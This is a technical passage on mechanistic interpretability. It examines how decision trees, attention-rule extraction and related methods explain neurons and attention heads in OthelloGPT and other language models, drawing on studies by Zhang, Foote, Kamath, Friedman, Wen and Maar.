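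A tree can also detect an XOR when its two predicates are unbalanced. If each is true in a third of positions, the first split explains 10% of the variance, which is easy to detect. On average, each of a square's three states occurs in a third of positions, and a given square is the last move or a flipped disc much less often. So relatively few pairs among the 320 predicates are balanced enough for a tree to miss their XOR.

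The way neurons combine facts is another reason to think that a hidden XOR would point to badly chosen predicates. If the residual stream represents two facts linearly, a neuron takes a weighted sum of them, and its activation rises with that sum, apart from GELU's small dip below zero. The activation therefore can't be high when exactly one fact holds and low when both or neither do. If a neuron does follow an XOR, earlier layers must have computed most of it, and their output probably contains a direction for the result. *Mine* is such a direction. Adding a predicate for the result would then let the tree replace the XOR with a single question.

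### Facts missing from the list

No tree can use a fact that nobody gave it. With predicates *p*₁ to *pₘ*, the R² of any tree, whatever its depth and however it chooses its splits, is at most

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid p_1,\dots,p_m)]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, among positions that agree on every predicate. In Othello, two games can reach the same board in different ways and end with the same last move and the same flips. If a neuron's activation still differs between them, the 320 predicates can't explain the difference. Comparing such pairs would directly estimate each neuron's ceiling, but there seem to be no published estimates for OthelloGPT. Predicates about earlier moves could raise the ceiling.

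Other facts, such as the number of discs on the board, can be computed from the individual squares. Leaving them out of the inputs doesn't limit how well a tree could do in theory, but a shallow tree still can't compute them.

The model's own mistakes about the board could also cause poor fits, since a neuron responds to the board as the model represents it. Singh and colleagues tested this by training trees on readings along the probe directions instead of the true facts. These trees did about as well, so the model's mistakes are probably not a major cause. However, the test covers the same kinds of fact as the original list, so it can't reveal a kind that the list is missing.

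### Single trees against forests

When a tree described a dictionary unit badly, Zhang tried to determine whether the cause was the tree or the predicates. For each unit, Zhang compared a single tree with a random forest of 100 trees. Each tree in a forest learns from a random resample of the data and can choose from only a random subset of the predicates at each split. The forest combines the trees' predictions, which usually makes it more accurate than a single tree but leaves no short rule to read. Both methods used the same 700 or so predicates and trees of at most ten levels. A unit counted as explained if the F1 was above 0.9.

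| Explained by | Transcoder units | SAE units |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Forest only | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| Tree only | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Zhang concludes that the list of predicates is the main bottleneck, since so few units gained from a forest. The share of units that neither method explained grew towards the later layers.

This conclusion is plausible, but both methods could fail even if no predicate is missing. The proof by Tan and colleagues also covers forests of greedy trees, so an XOR could make both methods fail. A unit whose activation depends on many facts at once could have the same effect, for the reason behind the *d*/*m* limit on sums.

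The comparison also does not test depth, because both methods had the same ten levels. One of the units Zhang inspected by hand, in layer 4, needed an AND of at least four predicates. The forest's F1 on this unit was 1.000 and the tree's was 0.889. Four conditions fit easily into ten levels, so lack of depth probably does not explain the tree's lower score. The unit was also active at only 50 positions. Four correct detections and one error give an F1 of 0.889, so the difference may come from only a few test positions.

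In Zhang's thesis, 74% of the layer 4 units that Zhang counts as interpretable had trees of five to ten levels. This is probably too high an estimate of the share that need more than four levels, because when no tree reached an F1 of 0.99, Zhang took the one with the highest score, however deep. A unit could therefore end up with a nine-level tree because the extra levels improved its score from 0.950 to 0.951.

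The percentages are uncertain as well. Single trees scored above 0.90 for about 50% of SAE units and 67% of transcoder units in the main analysis, but for about 72% and 74% in the comparison with forests. A different sample of positions might account for some of the gap, but the 22-point difference for SAE units is larger than the share of units that only the forest explained. A cleaner test would fit trees of four, six, eight and ten levels to the same neurons and score them on the same ordinary games.

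### Deeper trees and better searches

The simplest remedy for long rules is to grow a deep tree and then prune it, which means removing branches that add too little. A common method minimises

$$\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2 + \alpha L$$

where *L* is the number of leaves and *α* sets the price of each one. Limiting leaves suits Othello better than limiting levels. A tree that covers captures of every length along an eight-square line has eight levels but only 14 leaves, fewer than the 16 that a tree of depth 4 may have. Its longest path is also easy to follow, because it simply moves along the line.

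Other deep trees are much harder to read. One of Zhang's transcoder units in layer 1 has a tree of depth 8 with an F1 of 0.991, and its rule combines the history of the game, the board and recent flips. When Zhang set this unit to zero at one point in a game, the probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%, and the probability of one illegal move fell from 19.58% to 6.20%. The tree's rule for when the unit fires doesn't explain why the model did better without it.

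For an XOR, the better remedy is to search for the best tree as a whole instead of greedily choosing one split at a time. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) compares the two approaches on a small XOR problem. The greedy tree's first split is random, and the tree almost always makes errors at depth 2, although an error-free tree of that depth exists. Tan and colleagues show that the best-fitting tree can learn functions like this from few examples.

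A better search takes more computation, but the tree can stay just as small and readable. For one neuron and 320 predicates, a greedy tree of depth 4 compares fewer than 5,000 splits. Without shortcuts, a search through every tree of that depth would compare about 82 billion splits. *Breiman meets Bellman* reduces the work by choosing the best tree from a limited set of candidates. Another option that takes less computation is to test all 51,040 pairs of predicates for the first two levels and continue greedily from there. Like oblique splits, a wider search also raises the risk of chance fits.

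Iterative random forests are another way to find interactions. The method trains a forest, measures which predicates helped most, and trains another forest that favours them. After several rounds, it searches for sets of predicates that often appear together on the same paths. This could reveal, for example, that C0, D1 and E2 belong together even if no single tree is stable. The result is a list of interacting predicates, which someone still has to turn into a rule. The method would probably not help with a perfectly balanced XOR, because the first forest would give the next one no useful signal.

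There seem to be no published tests of either optimal trees or iterative forests on OthelloGPT's neurons.

### Predicates that summarise several squares

With a derived predicate, a tree can test a long condition in one question. For example, "C0 is flanked to the south" could mean that C0 is empty and a move there would flip at least one disc below it. The 60 playable squares have 304 combinations of square and direction with enough room for a capture, so 304 such predicates would cover captures of every length. The tree for a neuron that responds to two directions would then need only two questions.

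Many of Zhang's predicates are derived, including some about whether corners and edges are occupied. One transcoder unit in layer 2 is active when the corners and the left, right and bottom edges are full. Its tree has about four levels and an F1 of 0.993. On a 6×6 board these edges contain 16 squares, so a rule that tested each square separately would need 16 conditions.

The short rule is easier to read only if the reader already knows what the predicate means, because part of the rule has moved from the tree into the predicate's definition. If we counted only the tree's levels, "C0 is legal" would be as simple as "C0 is empty", although "C0 is legal" stands for an OR over up to eight directions and several lengths.

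Derived predicates can also hide how the model works. If "C0 is legal" is on the list, a tree may split on it even when the neuron responds only to one common diagonal, because the two often occur together. A fair comparison would give the tree both the derived predicate and its parts, then test it on positions where they disagree. For example, where C0 is legal only along a row, the neuron should fire if it responds to legality but not if it responds only to the diagonal.

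### Predicates for text

Ordinary text has no ready-made list of predicates like the one for the board. Tokens are the easiest predicates to obtain. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect tokens in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

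Most of these neurons respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Even these simple neurons can require a tree deeper than a limit of four, because a tree that tests for one token at a time needs five tests to cover five variants. A derived predicate such as "a form of the word *title*" would cover them all in one test.

Some neurons depend on the position in the text and hardly at all on the words. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found ten neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals. Their patterns are shifted copies of each other and together cover every position. Nearly any split on whether the position is above some number leaves a similar share of active positions on both sides, so a greedy tree would gain little from its first split, as with an XOR. A predicate that tests for the repeating pattern would solve this.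 The larger OPT models have no neurons with such regular patterns.

Rules about several tokens quickly make the list of predicates too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, covering just the current token and the four before it would take 250,000 predicates. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead built a separate set of token patterns for each neuron, starting from the training passages that activated it most. They studied a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer.

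In each passage, the method finds the token with the highest activation and keeps just enough of the text before it to preserve at least half of that activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding to see which ones matter. It uses another language model, DistilBERT, to generate substitutes for the important tokens and keeps those that still produce at least half of the activation. It joins the resulting sequences into a graph. Each path through the graph is an AND of tokens at certain positions, and the alternative paths form an OR, so the graph has the same logical form as the rule from a decision tree.

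One neuron in layer 4, for instance, responds to "category: reptiles" if the token "idae" appeared earlier, as it does in the scientific names of many animal families. The distance between "idae" and "category: reptiles" can vary, so a list of predicates for the last few tokens would miss this condition.

Foote and colleagues had 20 passages for each neuron, built the graph from ten and tested it on the others. The baselines recorded either single tokens or exact sequences of tokens that had activated the neuron. These are the average F1 scores:

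| Layer | Graph | Single tokens | Exact sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs were consistently better than the baselines, but in the later layers they missed much of the neurons' behavior. Foote and colleagues found that neurons in later layers need longer contexts and respond to more abstract ideas, which exact tokens express poorly. Even the scores for early layers may be too high. All the test passages were among those that activated the neuron most, and ordinary text would offer many more chances for false positives. The model also uses an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

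Human labels can supply some of the abstract predicates. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that match neurons to labelled properties of words, such as being a noun. The results also show that a match can easily mislead, since a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons from BERT identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for the best selection. A tree for one neuron avoids this problem because it can't combine weak evidence from many neurons, but it can use only properties that someone has labelled.

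Language models can now propose predicates without a fixed set of labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has a model describe a feature in a structured pattern language, which can require, for example, that a word appear in a political context. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a language model is given 30 tokens from inside a set and 30 from outside it, and writes a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". In a separate query, the model is given only the rule and selects matching tokens from a new sample, and these selections are used to calculate the rule's F1 score. The sample does not reflect how common each group of tokens is, which favours broad rules.

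Both methods give readable conditions that a tree could use. A short program can check a condition like "starts with b". A language model or a person has to judge one like "in a political context", and their mistakes would add to the tree's.

Some rules concern how tokens relate to each other, whatever the tokens are. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens when they are part of a repeated sequence, such as the second "ab" in "ab…ab". A rule made of specific tokens would need a separate clause for every possible pair, while the predicate "this token and the one before it have already appeared together" covers them all. The neuron gets the information about the earlier pair from attention heads.

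## Computations in attention heads

We can't fit a tree to an attention head as we would to a neuron, because a head has no single activation to predict. At the 59th move of a game, each head in OthelloGPT has 59 attention weights, one for every move so far, and uses them to combine 59 vectors of 64 numbers each. Over the whole game, each head computes 1,770 weights.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

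At time step *t*, a head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{Att}(x_{\le t}) = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i$$

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = (W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)$$

The matrix *W_Q* turns the residual stream at the current time step into a query, and *W_K* turns the stream at each time step into a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score *s*, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights *a* that add up to 1. The weights determine where the head looks. The other two matrices determine what it copies: *W_V* picks out information from each time step, and *W_O* writes the weighted average into the stream. (Most models also divide the scores by a constant, which one can absorb into *W_Q*.)

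An example comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". To copy the name, a head at the second "Aunt" has to look back at "Sally". Imagine a simple head that does this whenever the title before the name matches the current token, in texts with only two titles:

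| Title before "Sally" | Current token | Head looks at "Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | Aunt | yes |
| Aunt | Cousin | no |
| Cousin | Aunt | no |
| Cousin | Cousin | yes |

If all four cases are equally common, the head attends to "Sally" half of the time for each current token and half of the time for each earlier title. A tree with predicates about only one of the two time steps therefore has an R² of 0. A tree with predicates about both can express the match, but the greedy algorithm has the same difficulty finding it as with any balanced XOR. The single predicate "the two titles are the same" would avoid this difficulty, but it describes a relation between two time steps.

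Facts about the two time steps can determine the score, but the weight also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose the score is 4 for a matching name and 0 for every other token. With nine other tokens, the name gets a weight of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 9), or about 0.86. With 99 others, it gets 0.36. If one of the nine is a second matching name, each name gets 0.47.

### Tracing a score to pairs of features

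Kamath and colleagues explain scores with SAEs. If an SAE approximates the residual stream as a sum of directions *dⱼ* with strengths *fⱼ*, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

$$s_{t,i} \approx \sum_{j,k} f_j(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\,(W_Q d_j)\cdot(W_K d_k)$$

Each term in the attention score corresponds to a pair of units, one at the current time step and one at the earlier time step. The pairs with the largest terms are the ones that made the head attend to the earlier time step.

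In the "Aunt Sally" text, the largest terms suggested two overlapping heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. The second works only if the stream at "Sally" already contains the information that this is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced that information to other heads, which attend from a first name back to the title before it. The model thus compares the two "Aunt" tokens indirectly, by first copying information about one of them to "Sally".

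They tested this by scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" units at "Sally", but only in the key computation of a chosen set of heads (roughly 3–10% of the total). The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. Since the edit didn't change the information the heads copy, this is good evidence that the units control where the heads attend.

One head can also combine several matches. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary", the unit for "Mary" interacted with a unit for "the token after Mary", and units for an aunt's or uncle's name interacted with each other. Pairs with one unit from each group contributed little. A single rule for where such a head attends would describe only part of its score.

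In a harder case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow or, in another version, red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. The pair yellow–banana raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while red–banana did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

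Neither time step contains the fact "the stated colour is wrong" before the attention heads compare the two. A tree for a later neuron could use this fact as a predicate and fit perfectly, but it would not show how the model made the comparison.

The method leaves several things unexplained. It breaks down the scores but not the competition between them, so a researcher still has to look by hand for the tokens that draw attention away. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts. Some paths end in the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, that error hid how the model had identified 1945 as the right answer. A head may also have a different role in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool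 for investigating heads, inspired by tools that show how neurons behave across the full range of data.

### Features shared by several heads

All heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so several of them can contribute to one feature. Suppose unit *j* is active at time step *i* and unit *r* is active in the next layer at time step *t*. Head *h* contributes to the link between them in proportion to

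$$a^h_{t,i}\; f_j(x_i)\;\bigl(d_r \cdot W_O^h W_V^h d_j\bigr)$$

Kamath and colleagues compute this amount for every head and add up the results.

A head can add to a feature or subtract from it, so one head can cancel part of another's contribution. In a hypothetical example, head A gives 0.6 of its attention to a matching name and 0.4 to the token before the current one. Head B gives 0.4 to the preceding token and 0.6 to the first token of the text, where there is nothing to copy. If A adds the information it copies to a feature and B subtracts what it copies, the contributions from the preceding token cancel and only the name's remains. The clean match appears only when the two heads' weights are combined. Researchers call this attention superposition.

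In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that language models spread computations over several attention heads. They trained a dictionary to reproduce an attention layer, with each unit moving information along its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they limited each unit to one head, the dictionary needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The more flexible dictionary should do at least as well, so the direction of the difference is weak evidence. The size of the difference is more informative, as is the finding that single-head units more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

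The sharing may extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on information from the heads of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active units as two separate SAEs combined. A tree, or any other method that describes one layer at a time, could miss this sharing.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced whole attention layers with many small units, each writing along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, a layer of 12 heads became about 6,000 units, with 64 active at each token. One unit predicts "you" when the current token, such as "thank", was followed by "you" earlier in the text. It draws almost equally on two of the original heads.

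To find out how common this is, He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads that account for 90% of each unit's output:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over several heads. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the share at about 25%, which matches only the units that need three or more.)

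The units also resemble the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "36 + 62 =", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 satisfies all three.

Each unit has one activation per time step,

$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

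where *vᵢ* is the single number the unit reads at time step *i*. A tree could predict *z*, which solves the problem that a head has no single activation. He and colleagues fitted no trees, however, and their units separate what the heads copy better than where they look. In Pythia, groups of 64 units share the same queries and keys, and the results became much worse when He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower. They suspect that a match may need several dimensions, which would agree with the two separate matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" text. Most of the units were also inactive, and the reconstruction still has errors.

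Jermyn and colleagues' biggest open question is also why models attend where they do. When they tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key units, about a thousand units that match repeated text accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Adding more units did not bring it closer to the model's own patterns.

### Extracting rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to turn the weights of heads into readable rules. They trained a separate SAE, with 2,048 units, on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For an output unit with direction *u*, they use two numbers:

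$$\text{value-score}(k) = u \cdot W_V d_k, \qquad \text{attn-score}(q,k) = (W_Q d_q)\cdot(W_K d_k)$$

The value score measures how strongly an earlier feature *k* activates the output unit if the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a current feature *q* makes the head attend to *k*. Different combinations of these scores give three types of rule.

A skip-gram rule activates the unit when *k* appears earlier and *q* is present now, with any number of tokens between them, and both scores are positive. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks", which makes "English" more likely. An absence rule does the opposite. For example, "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely because "Montreal" attracts attention but has a low or negative value score.

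A counting rule depends on the number of occurrences. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the first token of the text and to every "games", and almost no attention to anything else. If "games" occurs *n* times, its occurrences get a total weight of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for one, two and three occurrences. A threshold of 0.7 would then require at least three occurrences. If *n* tokens activate the unit and *m* tokens suppress it equally strongly, their net effect is (*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is positive only when *n* is larger than *m*.

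To find the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues described the residual stream with an existing SAE of 24,576 units, which allows about 600 million pairs of *q* and *k*. For each output unit, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores. The second uses a small amount of training text to estimate how much strengthening the pair's effect on attention would change the output. The final description is an OR of the best pairs, which makes it a DNF rule with two conditions in each clause.

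Friedman and colleagues tested 100 output units per head and concluded that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of them well. The second ranking detected more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false positives. Units in later layers needed more rules and had lower F1 scores.

Some units were simple to explain. One in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If", and that single pair explains most of its behaviour. Another unit responds to texts about cars through many pairs, such as "vehicle" or "truck" followed by "sober" or "cruise".

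The test was lenient in much the same way as Foote and colleagues' test of their graphs. Half of its examples were the texts that activated the unit most, and the other half were random texts in which the unit was inactive, so the test was unlikely to reveal false positives, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. They also set precision to 1 for any set of rules that never predicted activity, which favours very short sets.

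A good score does not rule out exceptions. One unit is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" appears in the text. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" hardly suppresses the unit directly. It mainly draws attention away from "://". Someone who looked only at texts that activate the unit would probably call it a web address detector and miss the exception.

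Friedman and colleagues measured how common such distractors are by taking the strongest pair for each unit and looking for another key with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They found one for most units, though for the first layer alone they give the share as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. Only 5 to 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. Adding the distracting word to the start of such texts lowered the unit's activation, and each extra copy lowered it further. They found only a few counting rules, including one for "games".

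The method assumes that the feature that attracts attention is also the one the head copies. This assumption fails for a unit that detects whether the previous token is an adjective, because the head attends by position but copies information about the word's meaning. The rules also treat each pair separately, so they ignore cases in which one pair outweighs another. In later layers, the features in a rule are no longer tokens and need their own explanations, including how the MLPs changed them.

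### Attention rules as tree predicates

Friedman and colleagues did not use decision trees, but each type of rule could become a predicate in one. There seem to be no published tests of the following proposal. The tree's target could be a neuron that reads from the head, or a unit trained on the head's output.

| Rule type | Possible predicate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | The current token is in set *Q* and an earlier token is in set *K* | "then" now, "If" earlier |
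| Absence | No earlier token is in set *K′* | No "twitter" earlier |
| Counting | At least *n* earlier tokens are in *K*, or more are in *K* than in *K′* | "games" at least three times |

If a tree has a separate predicate for each of 100 key-query pairs, it might have to test all 100 before it could predict that a unit is inactive. If the pairs combine ten keys with ten queries, one predicate can cover them all by testing whether the key is in one set and the query is in another. But the sets would be too broad if the head responds to only some of the combinations.

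A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so the candidate pairs would have to come from the head's weights, as in Friedman and colleagues' ranking. Absence rules suit a tree because it can test for "twitter" after testing whether "com" follows "://". But the greedy algorithm may not find that test if few texts contain the distractor. Matches between identical tokens, such as "Aunt" and "Aunt", would still need a predicate that compares the two time steps.

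Skip-gram rules that refer only to moves would add nothing to Singh and colleagues' predicates for Othello, because "C5 came earlier" means that C5 is occupied. To add information, a predicate would have to describe something the current board doesn't show, such as who owned a disc at an earlier time step.

### Solving a task with almost any attention pattern

Accurate rules for where a head attends may reveal little about the model's task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types up to a maximum depth. For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, so one might expect a head to attend to exactly that bracket.

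Wen and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. They considered models with two layers, in which the first layer provides only the type and depth of each bracket. Let *u*ₒ and *u*_c be the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to the second layer's attention output. If one inserts *β* more copies of this pair into the text, the total becomes

$$v + \beta\,(u_o + u_c)$$

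where *v* comes from everything else. The model then rescales this vector to a fixed length. If *u*ₒ + *u*_c is not zero, enough copies will drown out *v*, and with it the information about the unmatched bracket. A model that works at every length must therefore have *u*ₒ + *u*_c = 0.

Each contribution is a vector that depends on the bracket, multiplied by *e* to the power of its attention score. For the two to cancel, their lengths must be equal, so

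$$s_o - s_c = \ln\frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_o\rVert}$$

where *v*ₒ and *v*_c are the vectors before that multiplication. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the current token. The difference between the two scores must therefore be the same for every closing bracket from which the head looks back. This balance condition is necessary as long as every bracket contributes something, and it is also sufficient for a suitable model with a large enough MLP.

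The condition holds even if all scores are zero and the head gives every token the same weight, so the head doesn't have to focus on the unmatched bracket. In that case, the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel after "[()", and the MLP can identify "[" from what remains. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models, with one head per layer, on texts of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but few attended to the last unmatched bracket as expected. For each design, they trained 40 models from different random starting weights and measured how much the attention patterns differed by summing the squared differences between the models' attention weights on the same text. The average difference was 2.20 with information about position and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85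 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to provide only type and depth, so the variation in attention patterns depends heavily on the rest of the model.

Another of their theorems shows that setting some weights to zero in one large transformer with random weights can usually produce close approximations of two quite different models, while keeping any one chosen weight matrix the same in both. Examining that matrix alone therefore can't determine which model it belongs to.

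Some of the variety among the trained models may come from imperfect learning. The models did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, and their accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues penalised violations of the balance condition during training. The models are also tiny, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't rule out readable attention patterns or contradict work that traces whole circuits.

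If a head attends uniformly, a tree could predict every attention weight exactly from the number of tokens so far. The tree would have an R² of 1 but contain nothing about brackets, because the head contributes to the task only through what it copies. It would be more useful for the tree to predict the head's output along a direction that later layers read. One could then test whether the model depends on the resulting rule by changing the head's inputs and checking whether the answer changes, as Kamath and colleagues did with the banana.

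## Features that depend on earlier time steps

Two Othello games that reach the same board with the same player to move have the same legal moves, whatever happened earlier. A model that represents the board could therefore discard the order of the moves, and a tree with the whole board among its predicates would seem to need no history. OthelloGPT's predictions appear to work this way when it is trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite a test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which that model treated the same board as the same state. The model trained on championship games did not, and predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

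Neurons, especially those in the early layers, don't have the finished board that the tree gets as input. In OthelloGPT, the model that Li and colleagues trained, each layer has access only to what the layer below has computed for the current and earlier time steps. If the model updated the board one move at a time, as a person would, each update would need the result of the one before. Every move would then take at least one layer, and the model's eight layers would be used up after about eight moves. OthelloGPT handles games of 59 moves, so it has to work on many time steps in parallel, starting from rough estimates that improve from layer to layer.

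Probes detect this improvement. On the 6×6 board, Zhang's linear probe classified 79.0% of squares correctly after layer 0 and 98.0% after layer 4. Maar found that on the full-size board, each layer's estimate is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. A neuron in layer 1 may therefore respond to an estimate in which some discs have the wrong colour. A tree fitted to the true board can't explain the part of the neuron's activation caused by these errors, even if the neuron follows a simple rule about the estimate.

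Singh and colleagues also trained trees on probe readings of the model's own estimate of the board, which partly addresses this. These trees fitted about as well overall as those trained on the true board. But most of the well-fitted neurons are in layers 5 and 6, where the estimate and the true board are nearly the same, so the overall comparison is little evidence about the early layers, where they differ most. The readings also describe only the current time step, so even a perfect fit would not show how the model formed the estimate.

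In principle, the current time step is enough to predict a neuron's activation. Only attention heads read from earlier time steps, so everything a neuron receives is already in the residual stream at its own time step. Earlier time steps still matter for the trees because the 320 predicates may not describe that stream completely, and because a rule such as "D3 is *mine* in the current estimate" does not explain what the estimate depends on.

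### Maar's Previous Color Circuit

Maar proposed an answer for the attention heads, which Singh and colleagues mention as an example of a computation their trees don't cover. It starts from Nanda and colleagues' observation that some heads attend only to one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes two kinds of these heads, one for the moves of the player about to move and one for those of the player who just moved. It also reports that heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the nearest ones. Maar found that most heads in OthelloGPT are of these two kinds.

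An attention head can pick out one player's moves without using the board state, because the players alternate. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined a head in layer 1 that attends to the opponent's moves. The largest contributions to its attention score came from the position embedding, a vector that encodes a token's position in the sequence, and from features for the colour of the current move.

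If position in the sequence mostly determines which moves a head attends to, its attention weights should hardly change from game to game. Maar measured them over 200 games and found an average variance of 0.0007, or a standard deviation of about 0.026. That is small for a head that puts half of its attention on one move, but it is close to the average weight of 0.033 for a head that spreads its attention over 30 moves. "Almost constant" therefore describes the large weights better than the small ones.

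The division into two kinds of head also fits the way the model labels discs. Two moves ago the same player was about to move, so a disc that was *mine* then is still *mine* now, unless a move has flipped it. One move ago the other player was about to move, and the same disc was *yours*. A head applies the same matrices to every time step it reads from. If it attends only to time steps an even number of moves back, it can copy the labels unchanged, and if it attends only to odd ones, it can swap them. A head that attended equally to both would mix the two labels and cancel much of the information. (A pass breaks the pattern, because the same player then moves twice.)

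Maar's hypothesis is that the heads copy each disc's colour from earlier time steps, and that the MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the captured ones. Since discs change colour often, a recent flip should count for more than an ordinary sighting of the disc. Maar doesn't give a formula, but one can reconstruct the idea as a weighted vote. For square *s* at time step *t*:

$$v_t(s) = \sum_{i \le t} c_{t,i}\,(-1)^{t-i}\,\bigl(m_i(s) - \beta f_i(s)\bigr)$$

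Here *m* is +1 if the layer below represents the disc as *mine* at time step *i*, −1 if it represents it as *yours*, and 0 if the square is empty. The feature *f* is 1 if move *i* flipped the disc and 0 otherwise, and *β* is the extra weight given to a flip. The weight *c* combines the attention of all heads and is smaller for moves further back. The factor (−1)^(*t*−*i*) swaps *mine* and *yours* when *t*−*i* is odd. If the total is positive, the disc is *mine*.

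A head can't multiply two features when it copies, but it can still give more weight to a flipped disc by subtracting *βf*. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who moved, so it is always *yours* at that time step, and the subtraction has the same effect as multiplying the vote by 1 + *β*.

In one of Maar's games, Black is about to move after time step 19, so black discs are *mine*. The estimate after layer 0 has D3 as white. It had D3 as white at time step 18 too, but at time step 16 it had recorded that Black flipped the disc. With invented weights, an invented estimate for time step 17 and *β* = 4, the vote might look like this:

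| Time step | Estimate for D3 | Label at that time step | Weight | Vote for *mine* at time step 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | black, just flipped | *yours* | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 17 | black | *mine* | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 18 | white | *mine* | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 19 | white | *yours* | 0.35 | −0.35 |

The total is +0.30, so D3 becomes *mine*. Without the extra weight for the flip, the total would be −0.30 and D3 would stay *yours*. In the real model, the layer 1 attention heads did change D3 from *yours* to *mine*, and the contributions Maar traced to individual time steps support the explanation that the flip at time step 16 caused the change.

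A tree would have trouble with the next step in the same game. White's latest move had captured D3, and L1N1411, the neuron behind Maar's flipping test, then marked D3 as flipped and *yours*. The neuron needs D3 to be *mine* in its input, but D3 is *yours* on the finished board. A tree could still predict the neuron from whether the last move flipped D3, which is on the list of predicates. Its rule would then include the neuron's effect as a condition and omit the colour that the heads had brought forward.

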